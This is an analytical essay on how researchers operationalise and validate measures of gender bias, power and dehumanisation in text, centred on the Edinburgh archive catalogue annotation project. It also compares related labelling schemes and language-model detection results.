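Bias can't be measured directly, the way height can be with a tape measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the word "construct" for an abstraction like this, which researchers have to infer from what they can observe. Socioeconomic status is another construct. Researchers might use income as a stand-in for it, but they would then underestimate the status of a wealthy artist who earns little.

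To operationalise a construct, researchers first decide which understanding of it they mean, because people may hold conflicting ones. They then choose something observable to represent it, which for biased text is usually a set of labels with definitions and examples. Annotators apply the labels, and the researchers check whether the results are reliable (similar text gets similar labels) and valid (the labels capture what the researchers meant to measure).

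A measure can work smoothly and still be invalid. Jacobs and Wallach describe American healthcare programs that selected patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their treatment. Black patients had less access to care, so their treatment had cost less than that of white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients one program selected were Black. Better predictions of cost would not have helped, because cost was a poor measure of need.

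Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity. Applied to labels for biased text, they lead to these questions:

- Face validity: do the labels look plausible?
- Content validity: do they cover everything in the definition, and nothing else?
- Convergent validity: do they agree with other sound measures of the same thing?
- Discriminant validity: do they partly measure something else, such as how often a text mentions women?
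- Predictive validity: do they predict related facts that played no part in the labelling, such as readers' reactions?
- Hypothesis validity: do they support reasonable hypotheses, for instance that older entries are more biased?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people use them?

Validity is a matter of degree, so no set of labels simply passes or fails. Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between annotators out of their account of reliability because it matters more for qualitative methods. Labelling catalogue entries is largely qualitative, so agreement is relevant here.

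### What the Edinburgh labels cover

For their 2022 dataset, Havens and colleagues built on the scheme in *Proposed Taxonomy for Gender Bias in Text* (Hitti, Jang and colleagues, 2019). That scheme defines gender bias as wording that implies "an inclination or prejudice against one gender", such as "All boys are aggressive". The definition does not include power. Hitti and colleagues call bias structural when it shows in the grammar, as in "A programmer must always carry his laptop with him", and contextual when readers need background knowledge to recognise it, as in a sentence that assumes only mothers would want a child-friendly office party.

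The Edinburgh scheme has 11 labels, but only three of them mark wording as biased:

- Generalization is for a gendered term that refers to people who may have other genders, such as "workmen".
- Stereotype is for wording that conveys a narrow expectation about someone's behaviour or preferences, or that reduces a person to a single aspect.
- Omission is for wording that concentrates on one gender when others were also involved, or that defines a person by their relation to somebody else.

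Seven of the other labels record gendered pronouns, gendered roles such as "Lady", occupations, and whether the text refers to a named person in feminine, masculine, non-binary or unknown terms. Havens and colleagues included these to count how often the catalogue mentions people of different genders. The last label, Empowering, is for insults that people have reclaimed, such as "queer".

The labels match the power-based definition only in part.

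| Part of the definition | Closest labels | What has no label |
|---|---|---|
| Creates or reinforces inequitable power | None | Who has power over whom |
| "Simplified" words | Stereotype, Omission, Generalization | Little |
| "Dehumanizing" words | None | Comparisons of people with animals or objects |
| "Judgmental" words | Stereotype, in some cases | Criticism that involves no stereotype |
| Words that favour an identity | Omission and Stereotype, in some cases | Unequal praise |

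An annotator who found an entry comparing a woman to livestock would have to label it a stereotype or leave it unlabelled. By 2025, Havens and colleagues described a stereotype as a "reductive or derogatory" expectation, which comes closer to "judgmental", but the annotators had finished by then. The annotators also had no label for privilege. The closest thing in their instructions is an example about a man without a doctorate whom people call "Dr. Jazz". The instructions class this as a stereotype because women are often criticised for using the title and men typically aren't.

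The lack of a label for power affects what annotators mark. The instructions tell them to mark "Mrs. Elizabeth Smith and her husband went to Scotland" as an omission because the husband has no name, but the sentence doesn't obviously reinforce any unfair power over men. Havens and colleagues say that annotators considered social hierarchies when they applied the Stereotype label, and people with a background in gender studies probably did. However, the written instructions don't quote the power-based definition or tell annotators to consider who is dominant and who is minoritised.

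The 2022 paper adopts the power-based definition, but an appendix also adopts Hitti and colleagues' definition of contextual bias for the text collection behind the dataset. Jacobs and Wallach would ask which definition the labels are meant to represent. The labels fit Hitti and colleagues' definition at least as well, since "prejudice against one gender" can be against men.

### Omissions

The Omission label came from the archive's staff, who told the researchers in group interviews that they found gender bias in how much less the catalogue said about women than about men. Omission became the most common of the labels that depend on context. The data the team later used to train its programs contain 4,032 Omission labels and 1,601 Stereotype labels across 11,888 descriptions. Havens and colleagues say that without the archivists they would not have known how important missing information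 was.

This is a good argument for consulting people who know the text, but the count probably overstates how often the catalogue's descriptions slight women. Two of the three annotators who used the label applied it to any incomplete name unless the full name appeared in the same description, so a man listed as "Mr. Cane" could add to the total.

The label also misses the most serious omissions. One description reports that Yolanda Sonnabend shared the copyright of a book with the biologist C. H. Waddington but "was not credited as an illustrator". If the cataloguer had not mentioned this, an annotator who read only the catalogue could not have known about the omission. To find women whom the catalogue leaves out altogether, someone would have to check the records themselves.

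### How far the annotators agreed

Five women labelled the text. One was the lead researcher, and the other four were doctoral students with experience in gender studies, archives or both. Havens and colleagues paid them £18.52 an hour, nearly twice the minimum wage. They hired specialists because they doubted the validity and ethics of using anonymous online workers. The work took about 400 hours and covered 24,474 sentences, although an appendix gives a count of 15,419. At least two people labelled every description, and three labelled a tenth of the text.

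Three pairs of annotators can be compared for each label. Overlapping passages count as agreement.

| Label | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered Pronoun | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Gendered Role | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Occupation | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Omission | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Stereotype | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Generalization | 0.07 | 0.56 |

Annotators agreed much more about gendered words than about bias. The comparison is a little unfair, because a program had already marked the pronouns, roles and occupations. The annotators only had to correct its mistakes, so two people who left the same mark alone would count as agreeing. Still, it is not surprising that people find pronouns such as "she" easier to identify than stereotypes.

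Havens and colleagues attribute the low scores to the subjectivity of gender bias, but some of the disagreement had simpler causes. Annotators could not reliably distinguish Generalization from Gendered Role, so the team rewrote both definitions after the annotation. In a set of 485 files, the lead annotator marked 4,635 passages as omissions, while another annotator marked 2,290. Even if all the second annotator's marks had matched the lead annotator's, their F1 would have been only about 0.66. The second annotator had not marked incomplete names if the full name appeared anywhere in the same collection, a difference that clearer instructions could have settled.

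Other disagreements seem to be about bias itself. Two annotators marked 195 and 94 stereotypes in the same 57 files and agreed on only 34. One of them labelled men's honours and achievements as stereotypes because she thought the catalogue consistently recorded such details for areas of life that men had dominated and was vaguer about areas that women had dominated. She labelled women's honours as Empowering, although the instructions reserved that label for reclaimed insults. She may have come closer than anyone to applying the privilege part of the definition, which had no label of its own, and this probably lowered her agreement scores.

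A second round of labelling would help to separate these causes. If annotators relabelled the same entries a month later and each gave mostly the same labels as before, but they still disagreed with each other, they would probably hold different standards. If their own labels changed too, the task would be too vague or too tiring. Jacobs and Wallach consider this kind of repeat test especially relevant to fairness, but Havens and colleagues don't report one.

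People can disagree even when the task is narrower. Hitti and colleagues asked online workers only whether a sentence contained a generalization about gender, and each sentence received three accepted judgements. All three matched for 637 of 1,627 sentences, or 39%. The sentences were split about evenly between the two verdicts, so random guessing would have produced agreement on about 25% of them. But *Gender Bias in Text* (2022) reports higher agreement on another labelled dataset, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75.

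### Merging the labels

Researchers usually need one set of labels to train a program, so they have to decide what to do when annotators disagree. Havens and colleagues first looked for common mistakes in each annotator's work. For names and gendered words, they used a majority vote where three people had labelled the same words differently. For Stereotype and Omission, they kept every label anyone had applied, except obvious mistakes. Removing duplicates reduced the total from 76,543 labels to 55,260.

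Keeping every label has a large effect on how much bias researchers count in a dataset. Ana and Ben, from the earlier example, marked 40 and 50 of 100 descriptions as containing an omission, including 27 that they both marked. From the same judgements, an archive could report that 63% of its descriptions were biased if it kept every label (40 + 50 − 27), or 27% if it required both people to agree.

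Havens and colleagues chose this rule because they hold that conflicting labels may all be valid, and they did not want a majority to overrule anyone's perspective on bias. The rule also suits an archive that plans to check every flagged entry by hand, since a false alarm only takes some time to dismiss. But it treats perspectives unequally, because one annotator's judgment that a phrase is biased always stands, even if others considered the phrase and found it harmless. The merged labels also don't show whether everybody objected to a phrase or only one person did. The team planned to publish each annotator's labels separately as well, which would let other researchers recover the disagreements.

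Merging also makes annotators look more consistent. Every description Ana marked is in the merged set, so her precision against it is 1. Her recall is 40/63, which gives an F1 of 0.78. Ben's F1 is 0.88, but their F1 with each other is still 0.60.

### Why a program scored higher than people

In 2025, Havens and colleagues reported on programs they had trained to label whole descriptions as containing an omission, a stereotype, both or neither. They used a fairly simple method that represents a description by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. They avoided large pre-trained language models because these might bring in biases from other text. They trained each program on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on all the data.

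| Comparison | Omission | Stereotype | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Annotators with the merged labels | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Simplest program with the merged labels | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Best program with the merged labels | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The best program also received another program's guesses about people's names and occupations, which improved its score slightly.

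The 0.43 measures how well annotators matched each other, while the 0.76 measures how well the program matched the merged labels it had learned from. The two figures therefore don't show that the program recognises bias better than people do. Training on those labels can help the program predict them without making it a better judge of bias.

The program also had an easier task, because it only had to decide whether a description contained a stereotype. To agree, two annotators also had to mark overlapping words. If Ana marks the first sentence of a description and Ben marks the last, they agree that it contains a stereotype but disagree about where.

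Measured against the merged labels, the annotators did slightly better than the program overall. This comparison is fairer in one way, but it favours the annotators because the merged set contains their own labels. A better test would be to have a new annotator label whole descriptions, then compare that person's labels and the program's with the same merged set.

The scores show that the labels follow patterns in the words, since a program could not have learned random labels. The best program may also be useful to an archive. For every 100 descriptions with an Omission label, it found about 57 and wrongly flagged about 10 others. Staff could start with the descriptions it flags, but they would miss many omissions if they checked only those.

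Havens (2024), in *Recalibrating machine learning for social biases*, concludes that a program can automate the annotation of gender bias, but that any one approach is harder to generalise because bias is subjective. The first claim is true if it means that a program can reproduce the combined labels of these five women. Doing so amounts to detecting unfair power only if the labels themselves identify it. A program that relies mostly on which words are present might, for instance, flag entries because they contain "wife" or "Mrs.", and it could still get a high F1 if annotators often labelled such entries.

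### What archive staff thought

Havens and colleagues then showed the labels to the ten heritage staff at their workshop. The participants discussed three labelled descriptions and charts of how often each label appeared across the collections. They were interested in using the programs to find entries for a person to review, but they objected to several of the labels.

Participants first worried that the labels marked words such as "Mrs." for deletion, which could remove a woman's only identifier. The researchers replied that the labels were only meant to make possible bias easier to find. One participant then suggested using the labels to list every "Mrs." in the catalogue, which could help staff find women whose contributions nobody has researched.

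Participants also objected to the label for "Elizabeth II", which was Unknown. Annotators were supposed to judge gender only from words such as "she" or "Lady" in the same description. This rule prevents some wrong guesses when a person's gender is uncertain, but it also causes mistakes about people whose gender is well known. The entry contained no such word about Elizabeth II, so the queen was not counted as a woman. One participant pointed out that this hides the fact that some women held power.

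The same participant asked why "housekeeping" had no Occupation label. The label covers only paid job titles, so it excludes much of the work that women did. Havens and colleagues accept the criticism and say that the labels reinforced the bias they were meant to challenge. The team had hoped to combine these labels with employment statistics to estimate how well the catalogue represents each gender. Counting only paid work is reasonable for that purpose, but an archive that wants to know whose work appears in its catalogue would need a broader label.

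The word "housekeeping" is a poor example, however. It seems to come from the University of Edinburgh Heritage Collections' *Press cuttings, 1944-1945*, an entry for a folder that belonged to Florence Jewel Baillie. The folder contains articles on the theologians Dietrich Bonhoeffer and Reinhold Niebuhr, on the Second World War, and on "housekeeping tips and matters of general interest to Florence Jewel Baillie". Here, housekeeping is a newspaper topic. The entry doesn't say that Baillie kept house, paid or unpaid.

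The same entry had a Stereotype label, which caused the longest argument. One participant asked whether it got the label simply because it associated a woman with housekeeping. Another worried that the label could be "doing her a huge injustice if her life's mission was housekeeping". A third thought the problem was the phrase "general interest", because the entry could have called Baillie an avid researcher of Bonhoeffer and the war but instead made her sound like a casual reader.

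The third reading is the most persuasive, because it explains how the wording might lower Baillie's standing. But a folder of cuttings is weak evidence that someone was an avid researcher, and the cataloguer may just have needed a phrase for everything else in it. Seeing how the catalogue describes similar folders that belonged to men would help. The instructions required annotators to write a short note explaining each Stereotype label. Such a note would not have settled the argument, but participants would have known from it which of the three complaints they were discussing.

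Baillie's biography in the catalogue is a clearer case. According to the University of Edinburgh Heritage Collections' *Papers of Florence Jewel Baillie, 1897-1969*, she volunteered with the British forces in France during the First World War and met her husband, John, there. The entry says that she "took an active interest in her husband's work", and lists her travels with him, her charitable committees and her care of houses for missionaries on leave. Havens and colleagues use this as an example of the stereotype that a wife plays a supporting role.

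The sentence may be accurate, and some of what it lists was clearly support for her husband. But it presents the committees as part of his work, when they may have been her own. This fits the power-based definition fairly well, since it simplifies her life in a way that ranks it below his. If the records show that she joined the committees independently, an archivist could fix the problem by describing them in a separate sentence.

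Participants also discussed who should decide when people disagree about a term, as with a request to replace "Highland traveler", which someone in the records had used to describe themselves. Havens and colleagues report that participants found the session "intimidating" and "self-revealing", and think this may have made them less willing to speak. Participants may therefore have had objections they did not raise.

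### Testing the labels further

The workshop mainly tested face validity, meaning whether the labels looked plausible to people who knew the collections. It also gave a hint of convergent validity, because one participant recognised three of the collections with the most labels for bias as ones with records of eugenics, misogyny, imperialism or gender stereotyping. She added that the program might have flagged them for other reasons. People can also easily find an explanation for a high count after seeing it. When a collection of slides had a high count, another participant suspected a fault in the data, while the first was unsurprised because the images dated from the height of the British Empire.

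Havens and colleagues could test this properly by asking staff to rank familiar collections by how biased they expect the descriptions to be, before anyone sees the program's results. The workshop participants suggested something similar. To test discriminant validity, the team could write pairs of entries with the same gendered words, only one of which demeans anyone, and check whether the program tells them apart. To test predictive validity, they would need evidence from readers, such as whether visitors think less of Baillie after reading the original sentence than after reading a revised one. The team would still need these tests if a modern language model replaced the annotators. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that researchers use as judges.

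The labels might not work elsewhere, even if they passed every test in Edinburgh. The annotators read part of one British catalogue, in which many entries describe ministers, doctors and professors. A program that learned from their labels might do badly on job advertisements or tweets, where people seldom write "his wife". In German or Hebrew, where many words for people have grammatical gender, the Gendered Role label would apply to so much of the text that it would be less useful as a clue.

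Other kinds of bias would need different labels. English marks gender in pronouns and titles, which gave the annotators and the programs something to look for, but it has no equivalent for race or class. An entry for a colonial photograph might name a British officer and call everyone else "natives". The idea behind the Omission label fits that entry well, but the Edinburgh instructions define the label by gender, so an annotator who followed them strictly would leave the entry unmarked if everyone in the photograph were a man.

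The project also produced little evidence about people who are neither men nor women. It set out to include them, but the annotators never used the Non-binary label. Havens and colleagues point out that the catalogue may still describe such people, since cataloguers wrote most entries about other people and may not have known how those people saw themselves. Adding annotators would not solve this, because the text may not contain the information.

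## How else have power and dehumanising wording been turned into labels?

The Edinburgh scheme has no label for unequal power or for dehumanising words. Other researchers have tried to label or measure both, usually without starting from Havens and colleagues' definition.

### What a post implies

Biased remarks often leave the objectionable part unsaid. For example, most listeners will take "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" to imply that women are less qualified. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) asked people to write down such implications.

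Three online workers read each of 44,671 posts collected from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. They first judged whether the post could offend anyone, whether its author meant to offend, and whether it was sexual. If they thought it might be offensive, they said whether it targeted a group. If it did, they named the group and wrote down the stereotypes the post implied, in simple forms such as "women are ...". They also guessed whether the author belonged to the group, since people sometimes use an insult differently within their own group. This produced about 34,000 pairs of a group and an implied stereotype, covering 1,414 groups.

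Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51 for whether a post was offensive and 0.48 for whether it targeted a group. Pairs of workers agreed 94% of the time on whether the author belonged to the group, but alpha was only 0.17 because almost everybody answered "no".

The researchers then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to fill in the labels. Its F1 was 0.79 for offensiveness and 0.70 for whether a post targeted a group, but it was worse at stating implications. In one post, a black pupil throws a paper ball at a bin and misses, and his teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. The workers wrote that this implies black men should be good at basketball, while the model generated "black people are trash". Current models would probably do better.

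The workers' answers can also be doubtful. One post's author says they are bothered by all-female casts but have "literally never noticed" the hundreds of films with no female characters. The post reads like a joke about people who complain about such casts, but the workers wrote that it implies women aren't good actors. If it is a joke, they recorded the view the author was mocking. The scheme has no label for whether an author shares the stereotype.

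Workers considered a post's implications about groups only if they had already marked it as possibly offensive. Few people would be offended to read that Florence Baillie "took an active interest in her husband's work", so most workers would probably not have reached the questions about groups. This order makes the scheme better suited to social media than to the polite wording of an archive.

Sap and colleagues describe the implied statement as the "power dynamic or stereotype" behind a post, but they did not ask workers which group has more power. When a post accused liberals of lying, the workers recorded "liberals are stupid" in the same format as a stereotype about black people. A researcher who wanted only the stereotypes that reinforce unfair power would have to decide which of the 1,414 groups lack power.

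*Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) takes a more modest approach, using language models to find and score the linguistic signs of a stereotype without asking people how harmful the stereotype is.

### Power in verbs

An earlier scheme, from *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017), labels power directly. It builds on the observation that a verb can imply who is in charge. In "He implored the tribunal to show mercy", the man has less power than the tribunal. If he "demanded" mercy instead, he would seem to have authority over the tribunal. The scheme also covers agency, which is roughly control over one's own life rather than over others. In "The princess waited for her prince", the princess has little agency.

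Three online workers labelled each of 1,700 verbs for power and 2,000 for agency. They saw placeholders instead of names, as in "X rescued Y", so that the gender of the people involved could not affect their answers. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency. The researchers point out that workers rarely gave opposite answers. If a neutral answer counts as agreeing with either side, pairs of workers agreed 96% of the time about power. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because 73% of the verbs ended up with more power for the subject and 14% with more for the object. Two people who guessed in those proportions would avoid opposite answers about 80% of the time.

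Sap and colleagues then applied the labels to 772 film scripts with about 21,000 characters, roughly a third of them women. They controlled for how much text each character had. When a character's share of high-agency verbs in the narration was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the character was a woman were about 61% lower. For verbs that give the subject power over someone else, the odds were about 37% lower.

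These labels show differences in how films portray women that simpler tests, such as the Bechdel test, miss. A film passes the Bechdel test if two named women talk to each other about something other than a man. *Cinderella* passes, but judging by the verbs in its plot summary, its heroine has much less power and agency than Elsa in *Frozen*.

A fixed list gives a verb the same score in every sentence. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) adjusts the scores to the context and transfers them from verbs to the people in the text. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) adds context at the annotation stage by having annotators judge verbs in whole newspaper sentences, in English, Spanish and Russian. It also defends imperfect agreement between annotators, because very high agreement would suggest an oversimplified task. Researchers still use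 this approach. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) applies it to Wikipedia's accounts of wars, and *The Shape of Power* (2026) has people and language models label social power in film dialogue.

However, better context does not settle whether the power is unfair. In "The firefighter rescued the boy", the firefighter has more power than the boy, and nothing is wrong with that. A history of slavery will be full of owners who sell and punish people, and a version with gentler verbs would be worse. Sap and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing averages for men and women across hundreds of films. Their definition is therefore statistical, with power as the measurement and equality as the standard. It would not help with a single line such as the one about the Picasso portrait, which has no verb.

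### What counts as dehumanising

The power-based definition mentions "dehumanizing" words but doesn't specify what makes a word dehumanizing, and psychologists disagree about it. *Beyond the Explicit* (Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues, 2025) bases its labels on the psychologist Nick Haslam's distinction between two forms. Animalistic dehumanisation denies people the traits that separate humans from animals, such as reason, morality and self-control. Mechanistic dehumanisation denies them the traits that separate humans from machines, such as warmth, emotion and a will of their own. Both can be explicit, as in calling a group cockroaches or robots, or implicit, as in calling them childish or cold.

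Other psychologists define dehumanisation differently. Some count only comparisons with subhuman creatures or evil superhuman ones, such as demons. Others study "infrahumanisation", in which people credit their own group with complex emotions and deny them to outsiders, often without hostility. Haslam doubts that there is a "crisp definition of dehumanization waiting to be discovered".

In 2021, the psychologist Harriet Over published challenges to the idea of dehumanisation. Assenmacher and colleagues adopt her point that comparing someone to an animal or a machine need not be harmful. For example, calling a strong man a lion or a reliable athlete a machine is a compliment.

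People can also express contempt for others while treating them as fully human. In 1995, the *New York Times* reported that Senator Jesse Helms blamed people with AIDS for their "deliberate, disgusting, revolting conduct". The last two adjectives express disgust, which many psychologists link to dehumanisation, but "deliberate" implies that these people chose how they acted, which Helms had to assume in order to blame them. If speakers can express disgust at people without denying their agency, a single label for dehumanisation may combine quite different things.

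### Thirty years of a newspaper

The report about Helms is among the examples in *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020), the first large computational study of the subject. The researchers measure four components of dehumanisation separately, rather than labelling passages as dehumanising or not. They use 93,977 paragraphs about LGBTQ people that the *New York Times* published between 1986 and 2015, and embeddings trained on the whole newspaper.

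They also asked online workers to read the paragraphs that scored highest and lowest on the embedding measures, 120 for each component, and to rate the attitudes in them.

| Component | How they measured it | Did readers' ratings support the embedding measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | How pleasant the surrounding words are, and whether verbs imply approval | Yes |
| Denial of agency | The agency labels for verbs, and how dominant the nearby words in an embedding are | No |
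| Moral disgust | Closeness in an embedding to words such as "sin" and "pervert" | Yes |
| Vermin metaphors | Closeness in an embedding to words such as "rats" and "cockroaches" | Yes |

Most measures suggest that the newspaper's language became more humanising. Over the 30 years, "gay" moved away from the words for disgust and vermin and towards more pleasant ones. Agency was the exception, since the verbs suggested a fall and the embeddings a rise.

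The word "homosexual" did not improve in the same way. In 2015, the words nearest to it in the embedding included "pedophilia", "adultery" and "infanticide", while those nearest to "gay" included "marriage", "couples" and "equality". Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that "homosexual" has become a sign of more dehumanising attitudes. They also cite a survey experiment that gives some evidence that the choice of word affects readers. Respondents expressed less support for "homosexual rights" than for "gay and lesbian rights", and the difference came mainly from those with authoritarian views.

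The newspaper's rules may explain part of the contrast. By 2013, it allowed "homosexual" only in references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, and in quotations and paraphrases. Under these rules, the word would appear more often beside hostile opinions, even if the newspaper's attitude to gay people had improved. It had also become rare, appearing in 208 paragraphs in 2014, compared with 3,669 for "gay".

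The measures do not distinguish a newspaper that dehumanises people from one that reports how others dehumanise them. The words around "gay" were unusually negative in 1999, when the *New York Times* was covering the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student. None of the newspaper's writers directly compared LGBTQ people to vermin, and only three paragraphs explicitly mentioned the comparison, all to criticise it. When online workers rated paragraphs from the newspaper, the gap between the most and least dehumanising paragraphs was widest for the attitudes of people mentioned in the article and narrowest for the author's attitudes.

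Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that repeatedly placing a group's name near words for violence and disgust could still be harmful. That may be true, but a newspaper would score better on these measures if it stopped reporting attacks on gay people, even though this would not treat them with more respect.

The word lists were themselves biased. The list that scores words from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant) gave "heterosexual" 0.561 and "homosexual" 0.333, so the researchers removed the LGBTQ terms before scoring the paragraphs.

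### Can language models detect dehumanisation?

Researchers need a label for each passage to train or test a detector. In *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024) label a text dehumanising if it contains at least one of five things: a negative evaluation of a group, denial of agency, moral disgust, an animal metaphor or objectification. Read literally, this definition would make "landlords are greedy" dehumanising. Mendelsohn and colleagues treated negative evaluation as one component among several, which is more plausible than treating it as enough by itself.

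Assenmacher and colleagues produced the largest set of labels that covers both of Haslam's forms. At least three people labelled each of 16,000 English and German posts from Twitter and Reddit. The researchers found many of the posts by searching for sentences similar to statements in psychological questionnaires, such as one that a group is "childish in their decision making". This method finds subtle cases that a search for animal words would miss. But much of what they call implicit dehumanisation, such as describing a group as irrational or superficial, could equally be called ordinary stereotyping. Models did better after training on the data, and giving a model a few examples in its instructions improved its performance by 12% on average.

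Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hate Speech*, tested four language models on 906 posts that an earlier dataset had labelled as dehumanising. One test mixed these with 906 randomly chosen posts, and the other with 906 posts containing other kinds of hate speech. Half the posts in each test were dehumanising, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The table gives each method's best result across several versions of the instructions, along with the vermin measure from Mendelsohn and colleagues.

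| Method | Accuracy against random posts | Accuracy against other hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 50% |
| Vermin measure | 54% | 55% |

The vermin measure did little better than guessing, although it had tracked changes across 30 years of newspapers. A weak association can show up in an average over thousands of paragraphs and still be useless for judging one post.

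Claude's result depended heavily on the definition. It reached 78% when only "blatant" dehumanisation counted, but its accuracy against other hate speech fell to 54% when its "subtle" verdicts counted too. Its F1 was still 0.68, which is misleading because calling every post dehumanising would have scored 0.67.

Saffari and colleagues attribute Claude's drop to the ambiguity of subtle cases. Another likely reason is that the dataset's definition emphasises words such as "leeches" and "rats". Its example of mere derogation is a complaint that members of a group "sound so silly" when they talk. That complaint might well count as implicit dehumanisation under Haslam's scheme, so a model could be marked wrong for following a different but respectable definition. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate, but the same problem would apply.

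The errors also varied by group. Models tended to mislabel other kinds of hate as dehumanisation when they targeted gay men, Chinese people or trans people, and to miss dehumanisation of refugees, immigrants and South Asians. A website's moderators who relied on these models might conclude that refugees were comparatively safe from such language and give them less protection.

Metaphors less insulting than "rats" are another difficulty. *When People are Floods* (2025) uses language models to look for several kinds of metaphor about immigrants, including water and vermin. A writer may use the common expression "a flood of immigrants" without contempt, but it presents people as a mass to hold back. That fits the power-based definition's idea of words that restrict an identity better than many insults do.

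### What an utterance does

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) classifies harmful language by what a speaker does with it. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed, separates three aspects of an utterance. When someone says "Can you pass the salt?", these are the words themselves, the act of making a request, and the effect, which may be that someone passes the salt.

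Corvi and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, apply this to the output of language models. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts. The harm is an effect, namely that the output entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, which is an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunities than others. This is close to the idea of reinforcing inequitable power, and their definitions of the three acts are more precise than most:

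- Stereotyping presents a group's members as alike and different from others, and treats some characteristic as a mark of real membership. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine".
- Demeaning also sets a group apart and lowers it, but without treating any characteristic as a mark of membership, as in "Obviously bisexuals are messed up".
- Erasing denies differences that matter within a hierarchy, as in "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing".

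They divide these acts into 36 patterns, some of which cover cases that other schemes miss. Praising a group as "so brave in the face of so much adversity" counts as demeaning because it reduces people to one flattering trait. Comparing adults to babies counts as dehumanising, which is a type of demeaning.

Other patterns are more contentious. The scheme classifies saying that a group "shouldn't get special treatment" as erasing. Some people say this to dismiss a real disadvantage, but others believe that fairness means applying the same rules to everyone. Classifying both as the same harmful act means taking a side in the dispute over equal treatment.

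Separating acts from effects should help researchers decide what kind of evidence they need. For example, Corvi and colleagues say that researchers can't tell from a model's output alone whether it discourages people from taking part in public life, and would need to study behaviour over time. But they don't apply the same rule to their main effect, the entrenchment of harmful hierarchies. They hold that a system entrenches such a hierarchy as soon as it produces the output, because the output reproduces a representation of that hierarchy. This makes the causal claim true by definition. If "entrench" means making the hierarchy harder to remove, somebody should at least have to read a sentence before it can have that effect.

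The scheme is theoretical, with no labelled dataset, agreement scores or model results. Corvi and colleagues outline how to turn it into instructions for annotators, who might struggle with its 36 patterns. The scheme also covers only individual utterances, so it could not detect patterns across many texts, such as a catalogue containing much less about women than about men.

### Where power comes in

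The schemes differ most in how they deal with power and in how much annotators need to know about the world.

| Scheme | What it records | Where power comes in | What the text may not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | Stereotypes that a post implies | Researchers assume that the stereotypes affect it | Common stereotypes and the author's identity |
| Power and agency verbs | Who controls whom in a sentence | Annotators label it, but only between the people in the sentence | Whether the control is unfair |
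| Dehumanisation measures and labels | Insults, metaphors and denied human traits | Researchers assume that dehumanisation leads to mistreatment | The history of a metaphor and whether the author endorses it |
| Speech acts | What an utterance does to a group | It is part of the definition of harm | Which hierarchies exist and which are harmful |

The schemes would label the remark about lowering standards to hire more women differently. Annotators using Social Bias Frames would write that women are less qualified. A verb scheme would presumably record that employers have power over the people they hire, which is true of any employer. A search for language about vermin or disgust would find nothing. Under the speech-act scheme, the remark could be demeaning, because it implies that women are less able, or erasing, because it rejects special treatment for them. Only the Social Bias Frames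 annotation identifies what most people would object to, and it leaves out that men hold most of the senior posts in many professions, which is a large part of why the remark matters.

After writing down what a text implies, annotators could separately name the setting, say which group has more power in it, and say whether the implication helps to justify that inequality. Researchers could then report agreement on each question. If annotators agreed about the implication but not about which group has more power, better instructions for reading the text would not help, because their disagreement would be about society.

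## What does the definition leave out?

The power-based definition may classify some texts in ways that surprise even annotators who agree about which group has more power. The table applies this definition and a typical statistical one to seven examples. The last column separates texts that the power-based definition excludes on purpose, texts that it covers but people could easily misjudge, and gaps in the definition.

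| Example | Power-based verdict | Statistical verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Like everyone from an expensive boarding school, he is cruel and rather dim" | Not biased | Biased, if such words appear more often with this group than with others | Excluded on purpose |
| Two messages with the same meaning in different dialects, which a program scores differently | Neither message is biased | The program is biased | Excluded on purpose |
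| "Asians are naturally good at maths" | Biased | Biased in the group's favour | Covered, but easy to misjudge |
| "I'm queer and proud of it" | Not biased | Biased, if the measure just counts slurs | Covered, but easy to misjudge |
| "Flat to let in Mumbai, vegetarian families only" | Biased | Depends on whether researchers thought to measure caste and religion | Covered, but easy to misjudge |
| "Kuypers claimed that the press favours liberal views" | Not biased | Biased, if the writer uses "claimed" mostly for one side | Gap |
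| A thousand entries about doctors, nearly all with "he" | No single entry is biased | Biased, compared with an equal split | Gap |

### Insults to dominant groups

Most statistical definitions are symmetric, meaning they treat the same wording alike whichever group it targets. An association test would give equally large scores to a newspaper that linked boarding schools with cruelty and to one that linked state schools with it. The power-based definition is asymmetric, because whether wording counts as biased depends on how much power the targeted group has. It leaves out calling someone from an expensive school dim, because people from such schools hold many of the senior posts in Britain and the insult doesn't reinforce anyone's unfair power over them.

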